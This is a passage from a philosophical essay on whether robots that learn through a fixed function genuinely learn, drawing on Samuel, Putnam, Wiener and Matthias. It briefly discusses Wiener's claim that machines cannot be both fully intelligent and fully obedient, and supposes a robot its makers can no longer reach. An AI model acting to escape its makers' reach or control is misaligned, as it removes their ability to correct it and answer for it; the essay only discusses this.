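Comparing robots with brains makes it harder to argue that the derivation diminishes what robots learn. If a brain also works by physical laws, its state at birth and the way experience changes it can be written as a function of the same form, with noise as an extra input if necessary. A violinist's playing would then be the output of a fixed function applied to years of lessons, but nobody concludes from this that she learned nothing or that her skill was complete at birth.

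Samuel saw this consequence and rejected it. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. This doesn't refute the claim that the program acquired its weights by playing, because that claim requires neither magic nor any view about human freedom. It may be a fair challenge to someone who thinks a checkers program has a will.

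Putnam criticised arguments that robots cannot be conscious because people made them and designed their behaviour in advance. He argued that it is only a contingent fact that human beings are not like this too. If we discovered that cleverer beings had made us and anticipated our every remark, these arguments would imply that we had never been conscious. The arguments also do not cover all robots, since a robot that learns may say things its makers did not anticipate. Putnam did not conclude that robots are conscious, and he found the usual arguments for that view almost nonexistent.

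The fixed-program side can reply better than Samuel did by pointing out that engineers choose a robot's reward to serve their own purposes, whereas nobody wrote human genes for a purpose. A robot's owner may also be able to read its memories, copy them into another robot or restore last year's version. Parents influence a child, but they can do none of this. Wiener thought such complete power would not last, because people want their machines to be both intelligent and obedient, as slave owners wanted their slaves to be, and the two are not fully compatible. Today's robot arms are still far from a test of that prediction.

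These differences are good reasons to hold a robot's makers accountable in ways that would make no sense for a person's genes, even if Matthias's responsibility gap remains in some cases. But they concern what people chose and what they can still undo. They would matter just as much for a robot whose learning depended on physical noise, and they would disappear for a robot its makers could no longer reach, although both robots would still have a fixed F.
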